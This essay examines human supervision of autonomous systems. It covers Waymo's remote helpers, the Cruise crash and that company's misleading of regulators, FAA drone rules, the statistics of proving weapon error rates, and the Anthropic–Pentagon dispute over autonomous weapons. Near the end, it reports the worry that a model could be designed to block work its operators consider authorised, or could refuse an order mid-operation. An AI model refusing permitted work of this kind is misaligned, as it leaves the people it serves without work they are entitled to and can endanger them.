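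### Seventy helpers for 3,000 cars

Driverless cars can still have human help. Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines and half are in the United States.

That is one worker for about 43 cars. If each request took 30 seconds and workers were busy at most 70% of the time, each car could request help only about once every half hour. In practice, the cars on the road could request it more often, since some of the fleet is parked or charging. A safety driver watches one car the whole time.

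The ratio is possible because the remote workers answer requests from the cars rather than watch them for mistakes. Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Congress a car requests advice when it meets something ambiguous and usually gets an answer within seconds. The car can reject the advice, and most of the time it resolves the question by itself. A team in the United States could make a stopped car creep forward at 3 kilometres an hour, but Waymo said it had done so only in training. Tesla is the only company to say that its remote staff can drive a car directly, at up to 10 miles an hour, according to Pixel Envy's *Autonomous Car Companies Will Not Tell U.S. Senator How Often*.

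Humans are out of the loop for most of a Waymo journey. The company's remote workers can help when a car requests it, such as when its software can't determine whether a road is closed. But if the software wrongly determines that the car can pass a school bus, the car sends no request, so the workers can't correct the mistake.

A drone designed this way would attack by itself when its software was confident and refer the decision to a person when it was not. That would reduce the number of alerts, but the supervisor would not be alerted when the software confidently mistook a van for an army truck. An army could use the car's design safely only if it already knew that the drone's software was rarely both confident and wrong.

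Outsiders cannot tell how much robotaxis rely on remote workers. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often these workers step in, and all of them refused to answer, according to a letter from his office. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from his office, argues that this leaves the cars' true level of autonomy in doubt. Markey has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate. He is a critic of the industry, and companies may want to keep the figure from competitors. But a regulator that wanted to cut the number of remote workers would need the figure, because crash rates measure the cars and the workers together.

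Cruise, a Waymo rival owned by General Motors, did let some information about its remote help become public. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise's remote workers had to help its cars every two and a half to five miles. By then, the cars were already off the road because of a crash.

### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her too, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a minor side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after such a crash, so it drove on with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

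Pulling over is sensible after most small collisions, which may be why nobody had noticed the danger. A safety driver who had felt the impact would almost certainly have kept the car still, and so would a remote worker if the car had needed permission to move after hitting something. That rule would have little downside, because a stopped car can usually wait. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a similar crash.

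Cruise's handling of the crash probably did as much damage as the crash. California's motor vehicle department suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them. The department said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. A law firm hired by Cruise and General Motors later found that Cruise staff had tried to play the whole video to regulators over a poor internet connection but had not mentioned the dragging.

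Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. A year later Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited the cost and growing competition, so the collision was probably not the only reason.

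This is good evidence that one crash can ruin a company that hides the facts. The evidence that one crash can end a whole technology is weaker, because Waymo kept driving in the same city and opened its service there to everyone in June 2024. Customers and regulators could tell the two companies apart. They might find that much harder with secret weapons, so a disaster with one autonomous drone could discredit a safer one.

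California was also able to suspend Cruise about three weeks after the collision because a public agency had issued the company's permit and could demand the video. No outside agency issues permits for an army's drones. The army controls the evidence itself, so its promise to tighten supervision after a disaster is worth less.

### One person and several civilian drones

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, also started with strict rules for small drones, which in 2016 barred anyone from flying more than one at a time without a waiver. It later gave waivers to companies that put on light shows, in which one person may launch hundreds of drones. One person can reasonably do this because the drones follow programmed paths over ground that the organisers keep clear of spectators.

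In August 2025 the FAA proposed broader rules for drones that fly out of their operators' sight. A company with a permit could run up to 100 delivery drones at once. To run more, it would have to pass the stricter checks for a certificate. Software would fly the drones while human flight coordinators watched and stepped in when needed. The FAA would sort areas into five categories by how many people live there and impose tighter conditions where more people could be hurt.

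This is close to the graded view of weapons, with population density written into the rules. But the limit of 100 applies to a company whether it employs two coordinators or twenty. The fan-out formula suggests that a regulator should also ask how often each drone needs attention and for how long. If ten drones lose their satellite signal over the same suburb, they all need attention at once, even if each one rarely fails by itself.

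A delivery drone that has a problem can land or return to base, and the worst it is likely to do is fall on somebody. An armed drone may attack the wrong person without any malfunction. An army should therefore be slow to copy civilian ratios of drones to supervisors, even where its drones fly just as reliably.

### The rule of three

A clean record can look more convincing than it is. Suppose every attack by a weapon has the same chance, p, of hitting the wrong target, and one attack does not affect the next. The chance of n attacks without a mistake is:

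(1 − p)ⁿ

Even a fairly unreliable weapon may get through a short trial by luck. The usual approach is to find the highest error rate at which a clean record would still happen 5% of the time, and treat it as the upper limit. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives:

95% upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 attacks without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. An army would need 3,000 attacks without a mistake to show that the rate is under 1 in 1,000.

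Kalra and her RAND colleague Susan Paddock applied this calculation to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

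Mistakes make the trial longer, as the table shows for a weapon.

| Wrongful attacks during the trial | 95% upper bound | Attacks needed to show a rate under 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | about 6,300 |

The trial can also reject good weapons. A weapon that hits the wrong target in 1 of every 2,000 attacks has half the error rate the limit allows, but only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 attacks without a mistake. Failing the trial is therefore weak evidence that a weapon is worse than the limit. An army that wants to avoid rejecting good weapons has to plan for a much longer trial.

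Waymo's 127 million miles were less than half of Kalra and Paddock's total, and they included at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but a fair comparison has to include his death because the human death rate includes all deaths regardless of fault.

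Kusano and colleagues could reach firmer conclusions with fewer miles because they also counted injuries, which are far more common than deaths. Armies could likewise count more frequent events, such as target identifications. Engineers can run targeting software in the background, often called shadow mode, while people continue to choose targets. If the program made 50 identifications a day, it would produce 3,000 in two months without firing at anyone. Experts could then check how many were right, including those of targets that nobody attacked.

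### Why war rarely supplies the data

All of this assumes that somebody can tell a mistake from a success. A car crash usually leaves witnesses, a police report and a damaged car, but after an air strike the attacker may have only a video of the smoke. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of 103 strikes by the American-led coalition in northern Iraq and reported in the New York Times Magazine in 2017 that one in five had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. An army with records that inaccurate could count 3,000 attacks without a mistake when many mistakes had gone unrecorded.

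A trial is also a good guide only if its attacks resemble the ones that come later. Three thousand strikes on trucks along one desert road would be very little evidence of how a system would perform in a market town. Even in the same town, the enemy can change what the system encounters by hiding fighters in ambulances or putting plastic sheets around propane tanks, whereas a robotaxi does not normally face drivers who are trying to make it fail.

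Updating a system's software also makes its earlier safety record weaker evidence. A unit making ten attacks a day would need 300 days to reach 3,000, and its engineers would probably have updated the program several times by then. Waymo has the same problem because its millions of miles cover many versions of its software, though it can learn fairly quickly whether a new version has more minor crashes. A weapon used a few times a week may be updated several times before anyone could notice that one of the updates had made it worse.

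The trial itself could kill people. A weapon with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would be expected to hit the wrong target three times in 3,000 attacks. This is a strong argument for collecting the data while a person must still approve each attack, because a supervisor who catches a mistake saves a life and adds the mistake to the record. The army would have to record what the software proposed as well as what it hit. Otherwise, a record with no wrong hits might only reflect the supervisor's skill, and commanders could use it to justify removing her.

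Exercises can provide evidence that war does not, because a test range can stage thousands of encounters with dummy vehicles and actors, and testers know exactly who is a civilian in each one. These tests are useful for finding faults, but they are a poor way to estimate a system's error rate in a real town because they include only situations the testers thought of.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

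A public dispute arose in early 2026 over how much evidence is enough. The Pentagon had awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Pentagon then reportedly asked the companies to allow every lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to allow the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

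In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that the safeguards they would need did not exist yet (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the technology more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. This is the argument for starting new technology under strict supervision, made about a weapon by a company that would supply part of it.

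The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the military did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*). But he insisted on using Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes and said that no company would dictate how the military made operational decisions. The Pentagon and Anthropic agreed less than their statements suggested, because under the Pentagon's directive a commander's decision to launch a drone can count as human involvement even if nobody can stop it afterwards.

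Amodei and the Pentagon were also arguing about a use that may not have begun. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any of the most advanced models inside autonomous weapons. In their public statements, Amodei gave no error rate and the Pentagon gave no test results to contradict him. A company may know more than its customer about how its model fails, but it knows less about the missions. A general statement about reliability does not account for the difference between a gun that shoots down drones at sea and a drone that looks for fighters in a town.

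On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. That label lets the Pentagon shut a supplier out of defence contracts. According to a later court order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses prompted the designation.

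Anthropic challenged the government in two courts under different laws, with opposite results. In California, a judge ruled in the summer that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. In Washington, a federal appeals court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the company's designation as a supply chain risk, according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design its model, Claude, to block work the department considered authorised. It based its decision on what the company did, not why, so the ruling did not depend on whether Amodei was right about reliability.

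On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the legal writer Samuel Morse predicted that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*). For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work.

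The Pentagon has some reason to worry, because a model that refused an order during an operation could endanger soldiers or civilians. But a supplier's refusal does little to protect civilians, because it binds only that company, and the Pentagon had contracts with three others. An independent test of a particular model in a particular weapon would protect civilians better, and Senator Kelly's bill would require such tests for unsupervised weapons.
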